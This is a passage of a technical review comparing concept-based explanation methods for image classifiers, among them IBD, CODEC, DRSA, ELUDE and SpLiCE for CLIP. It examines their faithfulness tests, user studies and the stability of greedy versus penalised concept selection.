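Cui and Fan also tested DETR, an object detector that places a transformer on top of a convolutional network. On 1,194 images, the one-step method had a mean error of 15.8 points for class scores, compared with 2.7 for integrated gradients on the same feature map. For class probabilities, which can't exceed 1, the one-step error was 0.98. One likely cause is that the gradient nearly vanishes when a probability is close to 1, as in the flat part of F. Their preprint is polemical, and they concede that the methods use different baselines, so the comparison isn't strictly fair. Still, the results suggest that a gradient at the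 feature map summarizes two or three dense layers tolerably but a transformer poorly.

### A separate list for every image

Basic IBD has one fixed list of concepts per class, but the gradient version makes a new list for each image because g depends on which units are active. With a limit of one concept, it would pick "sofa" for the first toy photograph and "television" for the second, although the photographs differ by 0.2 in a single activation.

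That reversal comes from the vector itself, which jumps from (1, 0.5) to (1, 2.5), so any method that had to pick one concept would switch, not just greedy selection. In a real network with 4,096 units in each hidden dense layer, one unit switching on should move g much less. But when two candidates are nearly tied, a small movement is enough to swap them, as when "sofa" and "television" swapped places after the class vector moved by 1.4% of its length. A little noise in the photograph could cause such a swap in the gradient version, whereas in the basic version it requires retraining something or changing the dictionary.

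Different lists for different images can also be correct. A nonlinear network may use the fireplace in one living room and the sofa in another, which a fixed list can't express. One could test whether the selection step causes the differences by adding imperceptible noise to an image and recording how much g moves and how many concepts change. If the list changed while g stayed stable, the selection step would be the likely cause. Zhou and colleagues did not measure this.

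The lack of such a test affects one of their conclusions. In two examples, VGG16 and ResNet18 correctly predict the same scene, but the VGG16 explanation includes "airplane" for a crosswalk and "sofa" for a market. Zhou and colleagues suggest that VGG16 may be right for the wrong reasons, while ResNet18 responds to more relevant concepts. That may be true, but they explained ResNet18 with an exact class vector and VGG16 with an averaged gradient, so the odd concepts could also come from the approximation. Applying the gradient version to ResNet18 wouldn't settle this, because the gradient and basic versions give the same result for that network. Comparing the explanations of VGG16 with those of its retrained version would at least show whether "airplane" and "sofa" persist without the gradient.

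### When the derivative has the wrong sign

More basically, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili argue that a gradient can misrepresent how a concept affects a class. They tested this on the AlexNet they had trained on captioned photographs. In those photographs, a "cat" caption rules out the class "dog", so the "dog" score should fall when activations move in the direction of that caption.

They measured this derivative at the fifth layer on photographs with all four combinations of animal and caption, so half the captions were wrong. The derivative was positive for every photograph, so by this measure, writing "cat" on a picture makes the network more likely to output "dog".

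The gradient can point the wrong way even when the concept classifier works. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili trained their caption classifiers on images with shuffled pixels, which look nothing like photographs, so the most obvious explanation for the wrong derivatives is a poor concept direction. But they obtained similar derivatives with a nonlinear classifier that evidently recognised the caption in real photographs. When they compared its outputs with the network's predictions, they found the correct relation, that the caption rules out "dog", with a score of 0.96 out of 1.

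They don't explain why. Perhaps any text on the picture raises both class scores, but "cat" raises the "cat" score more. If they differentiated the raw "dog" score, the derivative would then be positive even though the caption makes the prediction "dog" less likely. The derivative of the difference between the two scores would have the right sign. This would be a problem for any method that explains one class score in isolation, including basic IBD.

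The result matters for the gradient version because greedy selection picks directions with a positive dot product with g. It can therefore pick a concept whose derivative has the wrong sign, so IBD could list the "cat" caption as a reason for "dog". Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili didn't run IBD on this network and tested only one pair of concept and class, so their experiment shows that such an error is possible but not that it is common.

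### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, CODEC, that avoids both the class vector and the averaged gradient. CODEC decomposes the contributions of hidden neurons to the output. In the simplest version, a neuron's contribution is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. On the last layer of a pooled network, this is a channel's weight times its activation, which explanations based on Network Dissection use to rank channels. In earlier layers, the contribution depends on both how strongly a neuron responds and how later layers use the response. A neuron that responds strongly to something irrelevant to the class has a contribution near zero.

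For their main experiments, Melander and colleagues used ResNet-50 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For each image, they took the highest class score and computed every neuron's contribution to it by integrated gradients with ten steps. They summed the contributions over all positions to get one number per channel and image, and kept the positive sums. For each layer, they then trained a sparse autoencoder on these sums, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active directions. They call these directions modes, and each is a group of channels that tend to contribute together. The autoencoder learns three times as many modes as the layer has channels, without using human labels. On average across the layers, the modes reproduced 85% of the variance in the contributions.

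Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer examined. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones at other positions, but this correlation weakened with depth. Contribution modes matched individual ImageNet classes more closely than modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers.

Interventions provide more convincing evidence. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the best-matching mode and removed the channels with the largest weights in it. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise that class and little else. Across the 1,000 classes, disabling a class required removing fewer channels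 when they were chosen from contribution modes than from activation modes. IBD has no comparable result, because its residual measures how much of a vector the named concepts leave out but not the effect of removing those concepts.

Changing the autoencoder's random seed or penalty strengths made little difference to the results, but a dictionary no larger than the number of channels was less stable in later layers. However, Melander and colleagues summed all the modes that correlated with a class before comparing two runs. A stable sum doesn't show that the individual modes recur. For "black widow", different settings produced different numbers of modes with a similar sum.

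CODEC can replace IBD whatever layers come afterwards, because it uses integrated gradients, whose contributions add up to the change in the score from the baseline. The autoencoder then reproduces these contributions only approximately. Unlike IBD's concepts, CODEC's modes have no names, so someone has to look at images and name them. To produce these images, Melander and colleagues trace the gradient back to the pixels through a mode's channels. They found modes in a middle layer that contribute to "violin" and respond to shiny wood or to hands, including in images of other classes.

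### What IBD actually requires

The objection about convolutional layers combines requirements from different parts of IBD. Splitting the score exactly requires a linear readout, where the score is the dot product of the decomposed vector and the activations, plus a constant. Heatmaps require a feature map, and they add up to the contributions only if the network averages that map. Training the directions on pixel masks also requires a feature map, because every cell needs a label.

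| What IBD would decompose | Linear readout | Feature map | Training on masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last feature map, followed by average pooling and a linear layer | yes | yes | yes |
| Last feature map, followed by several dense layers | no, gradient only | yes | yes |
| Last hidden dense layer | yes | no | no |
| Average of a transformer's final patch tokens | yes | yes | yes |
| Class (CLS) token of a transformer | yes | not directly | not directly |

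The strongest reply to the objection is in the row for the last hidden dense layer. In AlexNet and VGG16, this layer outputs 4,096 numbers, and every class score is a linear function of them. IBD could decompose the class weight vectors at this point without modifying or retraining the network. The split would be exact, and each class would again have a single list of concepts. Zhou and colleagues' formula for splitting the score works for any vector followed by a linear layer, whether or not a convolution produced the vector.

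The price is in the directions and the heatmaps. Without cells to label, one would have to train on whole images that do or don't contain a sofa, and such classifiers pick up more of the setting, as the experiments on Broden objects showed. For a heatmap, one could treat the output of a concept direction, q_i·a, as if it were a class score and apply Grad-CAM to it. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that their method works for any differentiable output. The map would again be an approximation, and its values would not add up to the concept's contribution. (Relevant subspaces, which come up in the next section, also give heatmaps for directions inside a network.)

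In a hidden dense layer further down, the readout is no longer linear, so IBD would need a gradient there too. It would at least avoid the averaging error, since a dense layer has no positions to average over.

### Patch tokens and class tokens

A vision transformer that averages its final patch tokens and applies a linear layer meets all three requirements. The tokens form a grid, masks can label them, and the CAM derivation holds as it does for ResNet. The network must apply its final normalisation before it averages, because normalising afterwards adds a nonlinear step between the map and the score. The heatmaps need more careful reading because attention lets every token take in information from the whole image. A bright patch shows where the network stores information about a sofa, which may not be where the sofa is.

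Models that classify from the class token also have a linear readout, so IBD can split their scores exactly, but the heatmap is harder to get. In the last block, the class token gathers information from the patch tokens as they enter the block. The classifier doesn't use the patch tokens that the block outputs, so the gradient of the score at those tokens is zero and Grad-CAM would produce an empty map.

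One has to go back at least to the tokens that enter the last block, and accept the errors of a gradient because attention and further nonlinear steps lie in between. The class token also brings information from earlier blocks into the last one, and that part of the score can't be assigned to any position on the grid. One can use masks to train concept classifiers on patch tokens, but "sofa" may not have the same direction in the class token. Whole-image labels avoid the assumption that it does, but bring back the problem of context.

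CODEC needs neither a feature map nor a linear readout. Melander and colleagues tried it on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer with 12 blocks. They treated tokens as positions and the entries of the token vectors as channels, so they summed each entry's contributions over all tokens. As in ResNet-50, contributions were sparser than activations, and removing the channels of a contribution mode impaired recognition of its class more selectively than removing those of an activation mode. The advantage was largest in the late blocks.

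Activation modes correlated more strongly with the classes than contribution modes did, the reverse of what Melander and colleagues had found in the middle layers of ResNet-50. Yet in the deeper half of the network, removing the activation modes for a class hurt other classes more than the class itself. So a direction can be an excellent sign of a class without producing the prediction, which is a risk for any method that picks directions by how well they detect something.

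Overall, the interventions worked less well than in ResNet-50. The architecture may be part of the reason. Each block adds its results to a running vector that bypasses it, so removing all the attention outputs or all the hidden dense units of one block lowers performance by only about 10%. The test was also small, with six trials per layer, each covering ten classes and ten images per class. Melander and colleagues suspect that summing contributions over tokens is also a poor fit for transformers. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so it is reasonable to treat a channel as one feature wherever it occurs, but a transformer's design doesn't force an entry of a token vector to represent the same feature at every token.

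## How well the explanations did in tests

Between 2018 and 2023, several groups tested IBD by asking people to judge its explanations, by removing parts of images, or by comparing its concepts with those of other methods. They used AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50 and versions of VGG16, all designed between 2012 and 2015, so the results don't cover vision transformers.

### Crowd workers compare two explanations

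Zhou and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers saw two explanations of the same scene prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B". They rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable and wrote comments. Each explanation showed at most four heatmaps, drawn as masks over the brightest 20% of the pixels, with a concept name for each if the method supplied one.

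In the first study, both robots were the same network, but one was explained by IBD and the other by CAM, Grad-CAM or Network Dissection. Zhou and colleagues collected 200 ratings from at least 40 workers for each network and pair of methods. On average, workers found IBD's explanations more reasonable than those of each alternative, on every network tested. With 200 ratings, chance can shift a share near 50% by about seven percentage points either way, and by more if ratings from the same worker tend to be similar.

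The comparisons with CAM and Grad-CAM are hard to interpret because these methods show a single unnamed heatmap, while IBD shows several named ones. One worker preferred IBD to CAM because it gave "more pictures and details", and another preferred CAM because it was simpler. The comparison with Network Dissection is fairer because that method also shows several named heatmaps. For a photograph of a locker room, one worker preferred IBD because it named more things that locker rooms usually contain, and another complained that some of Network Dissection's concepts didn't belong in a locker room.

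These workers knew what a locker room contains, but they couldn't know how the network had recognised one. A method that ignored the network and listed the typical contents of a locker room would probably have done very well. The ratings therefore support the claim that people find IBD's explanations more sensible, but not the claim in the paper's abstract that the explanations are more faithful.

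In the second study, Zhou and colleagues tested whether workers could pick out the better of two networks from a single pair of explanations. Both explanations came from the same method, and both networks had made the same prediction. One network was always ResNet50. The other was AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 or, as a control, a copy of ResNet50 with all its filters mirrored. With IBD, workers on average rated ResNet50 above the three weaker networks and mostly judged it equal to its mirrored copy. IBD did better than CAM in this test, and about as well as Grad-CAM or marginally better.

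This result is more informative, because a preference for more pictures can't explain it. But ResNet50 also had the most accurate concept classifiers of the four networks. A worker who saw the label "door" in the wrong place would mark the network down even if the mistake was in the concept classifier and unrelated to the prediction. One worker commented that they favoured ResNet50 over ResNet18 because it was closer to finding the doors.

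*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the general problem with a fictional heatmap that always marks random words in a text as important. The heatmap reveals nothing about how the model reached its output, but it could still help people decide when to trust the model if it happened to look more plausible when the model was right. An explanation that helps people judge a model's quality is therefore not necessarily faithful.

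A better test would ask people to predict what the network will do. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) recommends forward simulation, in which people predict the output for a given input, and counterfactual simulation, in which they predict how the output changes when the input does. IBD, for instance, listed "sofa" among the reasons why VGG16 recognised a market. Researchers could cover the part of the photograph that the "sofa" heatmap highlights, ask people whether the network will still output "market", and compare their predictions with the actual output.

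### Three annotators judge the concept lists

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili compared IBD with their own method in 2021, using the last hidden layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365. For each of ten scene classes, they took the seven most important concepts according to each method. Three annotators marked every concept as relevant or irrelevant to the class, and the majority decided. IBD's lists contained more irrelevant concepts. Here are two of the classes, with the concepts judged irrelevant in italics:

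| Class | IBD | Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's method |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer field | pitch, field, *cage*, *ice rink*, *tennis court*, grass, *telephone booth* | grass, pitch, grandstand, court, person, post, goal |
| Topiary garden | hedge, brush, *tail*, palm, flower, *sheep*, sculpture | plant, hedge, tree, brush, flower, bush, sculpture |

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's method ranks concepts by how necessary they are for a class. A concept is necessary if the network never predicts the class without it. To measure this, they ran 10,000 Places365 images through the network and the concept classifiers. For a threshold t, an image is a counterexample if the network gives the class a probability above t and the concept classifier gives the concept a probability below 1 − t. They computed a score that falls as counterexamples become more common, and averaged it over all thresholds.

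This score can be high for a concept the network doesn't use. Suppose every photograph of a soccer field shows both grass and a grandstand, but the network relies only on the grass. The "grandstand" classifier still responds to every image the network calls a soccer field, so there are no counterexamples. "Person" is on the method's lists for "soccer field", "art school" and "dining hall", perhaps only because such photographs often show people. The annotators were also judging what belongs in a scene, which favours a method that looks for concepts accompanying the class.

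Conversely, a concept that people find irrelevant may describe the network correctly. Soccer fields, ice rinks and tennis courts are flat areas with painted lines, and the network may well use the same features for all three. If it mistakes clipped hedges for animals, "sheep" is a useful part of the explanation. The "airplane" that Zhou and colleagues found in VGG16's explanation of a crosswalk may reflect a flaw in the network, but annotators would presumably have counted it as an error by IBD.

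This test does not isolate the selection step, even though both methods used the concept classifiers that Zhou and colleagues had trained. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili excluded classifiers that failed an accuracy check, such as those that responded to dirt fields. They also scored each concept separately from its classifier's output on images, whereas IBD fits several directions together to the class vector. "Ice rink" could be on IBD's list because its direction is poor, because it fits the part of the class vector that earlier choices left unexplained, or because the network really uses such features.

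The test is also small, and its designers compared their own method with a rival. They don't report how often the annotators agreed or whether the annotators knew which method produced each list.

### Removing what the heatmaps highlight

A third test, which involves no human judgement, removes the parts of the image that a heatmap highlights. If the heatmap shows what the network relies on, the class score should fall quickly. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues used this test in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* to compare IBD with their own method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA).

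DRSA divides the activation space into several perpendicular subspaces, each of which is meant to capture a different reason for the prediction. It starts from a context vector c, which describes how the class score responds to the activations. For a linear score, c is essentially the class weight vector. If the columns of U_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span subspace k, the contribution of that subspace is

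R_k = (U_kᵀa)·(U_kᵀc)

For a subspace with a single direction u, this is (u·a)(u·c). When "hedge" is the only named concept in the toy network, it gets 2.6 × 2 = 5.2 points and the perpendicular direction gets 1.8 × 1 = 1.8, the same split as IBD's.

To choose the subspaces for a class, DRSA sets negative contributions to zero and maximises a combination of two averages. The first, over examples, is the square root of the mean of the squares. It is higher for a subspace that matters a lot for some images than for one that matters a little for all. For example, contributions of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2. The second, over subspaces, is the square of the mean of the square roots. It is higher when the contributions are divided evenly among the subspaces, so averages of 4 and 0 give 1, while 2 and 2 give 2.

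DRSA starts from a random division into subspaces and adjusts them all together in small steps, with no greedy selection. The result depends on the starting point, so Chormai and colleagues ran it three times and kept the best solution. The subspaces have no names, so someone has to work out what each one represents.

Chormai and colleagues gave each method four components per class and drew one heatmap for each component. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels, starting with the most relevant ones on all four heatmaps at once, and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The final score is the area under the curve of the class score as patches are removed, so lower is better.

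They tested IBD on ResNet18 with seven Places365 classes. The table also shows their results for one version of VGG16 on 50 ImageNet classes. The heatmaps came from either layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score back through the network layer by layer, or an approximation of Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

| Method | ResNet18, LRP | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley |
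|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided heatmap | 3.60 | 5.97 | 5.54 |
| Random subspaces | 3.23 | 4.07 | 2.96 |
| Network Dissection | not tested | 3.36 | 3.30 |
| IBD | 2.57 | not tested | not tested |
| DRSA without the model response | 2.40 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| DRSA | 2.16 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Largest error bar | ±0.40 | ±0.20 | ±0.25 |

IBD clearly did better than random subspaces, with about 62% of DRSA's improvement over them. The 0.41 difference between IBD and DRSA is about as large as the largest error bar. But the scores vary between classes partly because class scores have different scales, which affects all methods, so a class-by-class comparison could be much more conclusive than the error bars suggest.

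Even random subspaces did better than the undivided heatmap, so splitting a heatmap improves the score whether or not the parts mean anything. The version of DRSA without the model response replaces c with the activation vector, so it doesn't account for how the class score depends on the activations. It still did slightly better than IBD, although the difference is well within the error bars. Heatmaps seem to score better when they highlight different parts of an image. IBD would therefore score worse on the topiary garden if its heatmaps for "hedge", "tail" and "sheep" all highlighted the same bush, even if the network used all three concepts.

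The results also depend on the heatmap method. On VGG16, Network Dissection did better than random subspaces when the heatmaps were drawn with LRP, but worse when they were drawn with Shapley values. The Shapley results come from only ten images per class, but they are a reason for caution about IBD, which Chormai and colleagues tested only with LRP. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) reports that measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. It proposes judging a measure by its "diagnosticity", the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score.

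The gap between IBD and DRSA is also weak evidence about greedy selection, because the methods differ in many other ways. Chormai and colleagues fitted DRSA to 500 training images of each class, whereas IBD's directions come from Broden. DRSA's four subspaces in ResNet18 have 128 dimensions each and together cover all 512, while IBD's four components have one dimension each and leave out the residual. This may not hurt IBD much. In a related test on the same network, the single direction most relevant to a class scored 3.80, compared with 3.60 for the full activations. IBD's directions aren't perpendicular, so Chormai and colleagues also had to adapt its contributions to their framework. They kept the concepts that IBD had selected but computed new coefficients, which could be negative.

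### Selecting concepts with a penalty

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, chose concepts without adding them one at a time. Their method doesn't use concept directions. It takes the human labels of an image, such as "bed: yes, sky: no", and fits a linear model that predicts which class the network will choose:

minimise Σ loss(ŷ_i, W·A(x_i)) + λ‖W‖₁

Here A(x_i) is the list of labels for image x_i, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, ŷ_i is the network's prediction, and W contains the weights. The last term is an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which leaves only a few concepts, as in the lasso. The problem is convex, so the result doesn't depend on the order of selection. In a second step, the method adds a few unnamed directions from the network's features to account for predictions that the labels don't explain.

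ELUDE, unlike IBD, allows negative weights. When Ramaswamy and colleagues grouped the Places365 classes into 16 categories, "sky" counted against shopping and dining places, and "bed" against workplaces.

The tests measured how many of the network's predictions an explanation reproduces. For telling indoor from outdoor scenes, six concepts reproduced 95.7% of ResNet18's predictions, and a linear model with access to all the network's features reproduced 97.7% on the same images. For the 16 categories, 29 concepts reproduced only 46.2%, compared with 78.0% for the linear model using all the features. Adding eight unnamed directions to the 29 concepts raised their share to over 75%.

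One could test IBD in the same way by replacing every class weight vector with its named part, Σ s_iq_i, and counting how often the predicted class stays the same. That would be easier to interpret than the mean residual of 65.9%. (A footnote in *ELUDE* gives this figure as the share that IBD explains, but it is the share left unexplained.)

Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same 660 concepts as IBD for all 365 classes, and listed each method's six most important concepts for six randomly chosen classes. They conclude that the important concepts with positive weights tend to be the same. Their table supports this only weakly, because 8 of the 36 concepts on IBD's lists also appear on ELUDE's list for the same class. Chance doesn't explain this overlap, since random lists would share about 0.3 concepts in total. The agreement is strongest near the top of the lists, and in five of the six classes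 at least one of ELUDE's first two concepts is on IBD's list. The two methods' lists share no concepts for "embassy" and three for "movie theater" ("silver screen", "stage" and "seat").

Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, since IBD can't list ELUDE's negative concepts. The L1 penalty also favours common concepts such as "floor" and "sky", because a rare one can improve only a few predictions. Labels describe what is in a picture, while IBD's directions are based on what the network's features can detect. The low overlap therefore can't be attributed to greedy selection, but it isn't evidence that the choice of method hardly matters either.

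### Comparing the dictionaries

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, compared IBD's directions with directions learned without labels. Their method rotates the activation space so that each position in an image activates only a few of the new axes. They then named each axis after the Broden concept it matched best by intersection over union, as in Network Dissection.

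The tests used two scores. S¹ is the sum of all the directions' matches, which equals the area under a curve showing how many directions exceed each possible threshold. S² is the sum of the best match for each distinct concept. If two directions match "bed" with values of 0.3 and 0.2, and a third matches "lamp" with 0.1, then S¹ is 0.6 and S² is 0.4. The two scores are equal for IBD's dictionary because every direction in it has a different name.

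On ResNet18 and a version of VGG16 with batch normalisation, the unsupervised directions had a higher S¹ than IBD's, although there were only 512 of them to IBD's 660. IBD had the higher S², with a particularly large lead on ResNet18. On VGG16, even the individual channels beat IBD on S¹. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a network may represent one concept in several directions, whereas IBD learns only one per concept. Both scores describe the whole dictionary and don't depend on any class vector, so they don't measure how well IBD selects from its dictionary.

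The comparison did produce a measurement that helps to assess greedy selection. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained IBD's classifiers themselves and measured the angles between all pairs of directions:

| Network | Mean angle | Standard deviation | Smallest angle | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.67° | 3.77° | 45.5° | 99.5° |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation | 88.23° | 2.84° | 57.71° | 100.0° |

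The paper describes the directions as approximately perpendicular, which is reasonable for the average pair. But the smallest angles give a coherence of 0.70 for ResNet18 and 0.53 for VGG16. Both exceed 1/3, the limit for two concepts, so the coherence guarantee covers only lists of one concept.

These angles are probably between the raw classifier weight vectors, because subtracting the mean weight vector would bring the average angle close to 90°. By a rough calculation, the subtraction would probably lower ResNet18's coherence only from 0.70 to about 0.68, which is still far above the limit.

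### Whether the lists would stay the same

None of these tests measures stability, such as whether IBD selects the same concepts again after the concept classifiers or the network is retrained. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* counts stability among the properties that one can measure without human raters.

The published lists allow only a very limited comparison. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili report the same seven IBD concepts for "topiary garden" as Zhou and colleagues, but in a different order. This is weak evidence of stability, because Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili reused the earlier group's concept classifiers and may also have used its stored decompositions. For "living room", Zhou and colleagues show "wall", "sofa" and "table" as the largest contributions, whereas Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili list "armchair", "fireplace", "inside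 arm", "shade", "sofa", "frame" and "back pillow". Only "sofa" appears in both. This difference doesn't prove instability, because Zhou and colleagues don't name the network they used for their example, and a different network would have different class vectors and concept directions.

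## Choosing among named concepts in vision-language models

IBD needs thousands of outlined images before it can choose any concepts, and its dictionary is limited to the 660 names in Broden. Vision-language models avoid both limits. The best known is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues published in 2021. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs have the same length, 512 numbers in one common version. During training, the encoders learn to produce similar vectors for matching pictures and captions, and dissimilar vectors for mismatched ones. Every word therefore has a vector in the same space as the pictures, and that vector can serve as a concept direction. Adding "hedge" to the dictionary only requires embedding the word, without masks, a concept classifier or a convolutional feature map.

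CLIP can also classify pictures without further training. One embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a hedge" for each class and picks the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the image vector. So the class weight vector w_k is itself a text embedding, and splitting it into words would reveal little about a picture. Most methods for CLIP decompose the image vector a instead. If a = Σ s_iq_i + r, the score is

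w_k·a = Σ s_i(w_k·q_i) + w_k·r

The arithmetic is the same as IBD's, but the image and the class exchange roles. The list of concepts now belongs to the image, and the class determines how much each concept contributes. There is no heatmap, because the transformer versions of CLIP take the image vector from the class token.

### Making words reach pictures

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary of 15,000 concepts this way. They took the 10,000 most frequent single words and 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400m, a large collection of captioned images from the web. They removed sexual and other unsafe content and pruned the list so that no two concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

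However, the raw word vectors can't be used directly to decompose an image vector. The cosine between two CLIP image vectors averages about 0.3, as does the cosine between two caption vectors, but the average between an image and a caption is close to zero. Image and text vectors therefore occupy two separate cones. Training allows this because the right caption only has to score higher than the wrong ones. A sum of word vectors with positive coefficients stays inside the text cone, so it can't match an image vector.

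To close the gap, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the mean image vector from every image, subtract the mean concept vector from every concept, and scale the results to length 1. Positive coefficients can then build almost any vector if the list of concepts is long enough, as they can after IBD subtracts a mean. With up to 512 concepts, SpLiCE matched or slightly exceeded CLIP's accuracy on three datasets, but a good fit with that many concepts is weak evidence that the names are correct.

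### A penalty instead of a sequence of choices

SpLiCE chooses all concepts at once. With a now standing for the centred image vector, it solves

minimise ‖a − Σ s_iq_i‖² + 2λ Σ s_i with every s_i ≥ 0

The last term is the L1 penalty that ELUDE also uses. A larger λ gives a shorter list, and Bhalla and colleagues set it to obtain between 5 and 20 concepts in most experiments. The problem is convex. At its solution, every concept on the list has a dot product of exactly λ with the residual and every other concept has at most λ, so no concept is on the list because it was selected first.

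The "television room" example shows the benefit. Its dictionary holds "sofa", "television" and a "coffee table" direction that overlaps with both:

| Class vector | Greedy, two concepts | L1 penalty, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1, 0) | coffee table 0.94, sofa 0.45 | sofa 0.65, television 0.64, coffee table 0.18 |
| (0.99, 1, 0) | coffee table 0.93, television 0.44 | sofa 0.63, television 0.64, coffee table 0.18 |

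The greedy list changes, but the penalised list stays almost the same. It still includes "coffee table", although "sofa" and "television" alone would reproduce the vector exactly. If "sofa" and "television" both have a dot product of λ with the residual, their overlap with "coffee table" gives it a dot product of 1.2λ. That is above the limit of λ, so "coffee table" has to join the list with a coefficient large enough to bring the value back down. The 1.2 is the sum in Tropp's condition, which therefore matters for the penalty as well as for greedy selection. For the class vector (1, 1, 0), no positive λ returns just "sofa" and "television".

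Near-synonyms can still swap. Suppose "sofa" and "couch" have a cosine of 0.9, so pruning keeps both, and an image vector has dot products of 0.31 with "sofa" and 0.30 with "couch". With λ = 0.25, the solution is 0.06 × sofa, without "couch". If the image vector moves by about 4.5% of its length, the two dot products can swap, and the solution becomes 0.06 × couch. Halfway between, both words have a coefficient of 0.03. The change is gradual, unlike a greedy switch, but a reader who compares the first and last lists sees one name replaced by another. Concepts just above the threshold swap most easily, because the closer they are to it, the smaller the movement needed.

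### When a short list exists

Bhalla and colleagues also state conditions under which an image vector has a short decomposition. They imagine that a list of non-negative amounts ω_i, one per concept, generates both a picture and a text, together with everything that has no bearing on meaning, such as the lighting or the choice between synonyms. Their proof uses five assumptions:

1. Each picture or text contains only a few concepts, so most ω_i are zero.
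2. CLIP's vectors depend on the concepts and not on the lighting, the choice of synonym and so on.
3. The vectors are linear in the amounts ω_i.
4. A picture and a text with the same concepts have the same vector.
5. The vector of a concept in text is the embedding of its word.

The proof uses linearity to write the image vector as the sum of ω_i times the image vector of concept i alone. Under the fourth and fifth assumptions, we can replace each single-concept vector with the word embedding q_i, which gives a = Σ ω_iq_i with few non-zero terms.

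This shows that a short list exists, but not that it is the only one or that fitting with the penalty will find it. With 15,000 directions in 512 dimensions, many lists can fit about equally well. Some pairs of words have cosines near 0.9, so the coherence guarantee does not cover lists of two or more concepts, even if centring lowers those cosines a little.

Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the assumptions hold exactly, and they tested the third. They placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and approximated its vector by a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate vectors. For ImageNet, the mean weights were 0.48 and 0.45, and the approximation had a cosine of 0.76 with the true vector. For two captions joined together, the cosine was 0.88. If the two separate pictures were unrelated to the combined image, the cosine would be roughly 0.37, given the average similarity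 of 0.3, so CLIP does seem to combine concepts additively to some degree. But a cosine of 0.76 leaves 42% of the vector's squared length unexplained, some of which may come from the blank background and the shrinking of the pictures.

### What SpLiCE preserves and what it loses

To test their decompositions, Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt each image vector from its list and used it for zero-shot classification. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, the accuracy was:

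| Dataset | Original CLIP vector | Rebuilt from concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC 2007 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The losses were small except on VOC 2007. Yet the rebuilt vectors were poor matches for the originals, and vectors rebuilt from a dictionary of random directions were often just as close. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture the meaning in CLIP's vectors and leave out non-semantic noise.

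That may be partly right, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Classification only requires the correct class to score highest, so a vector can lose a lot of meaningful content before the answer changes. Content that has no one- or two-word name would also end up in the residual. For example, many ImageNet classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably, so the original word list had missed some meaningful content. IBD's residual of 65.9% can be interpreted in the same ways.

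The sign constraint is better justified here than in IBD. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative coefficients, the fit improved slightly, but the lists agreed less with human captions because the negative concepts were often absent from the picture, and people writing captions have no reason to mention absent things. In IBD, a class weight vector can contain useful negative evidence, as the "bed" example showed.

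They also edited the lists by setting the coefficients of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero on CelebA, a collection of portraits. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy for gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The names therefore match the information their coefficients carry, at least in this case. But the edit acts on the rebuilt vector, so it doesn't show how CLIP itself arrived at its output.

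Because the dictionary is not limited to the class names, some of the concepts found for a class can be unexpected. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman" in CIFAR100, and on inspection at least 70 of the 600 images showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. "Lilac flowers" was a common concept for monarch butterflies in ImageNet, and nearly half of the validation images contain purple flowers. But unexpected concepts do not always describe what is in the images. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for "kimono", although all the images show real people.

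### Greedy selection as a series of questions

In a small user study, Bhalla and colleagues showed people the top six concepts for 20 ImageNet pictures. They found SpLiCE's lists more relevant and informative than those of two other methods. One of these was IP-OMP, which Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal published in 2023. Like SpLiCE, it represents CLIP image vectors as short sums of concepts, but it selects greedily, allows negative coefficients and uses a separate dictionary for each task. Because the methods differ in several ways, the study can't show which selection rule is better.

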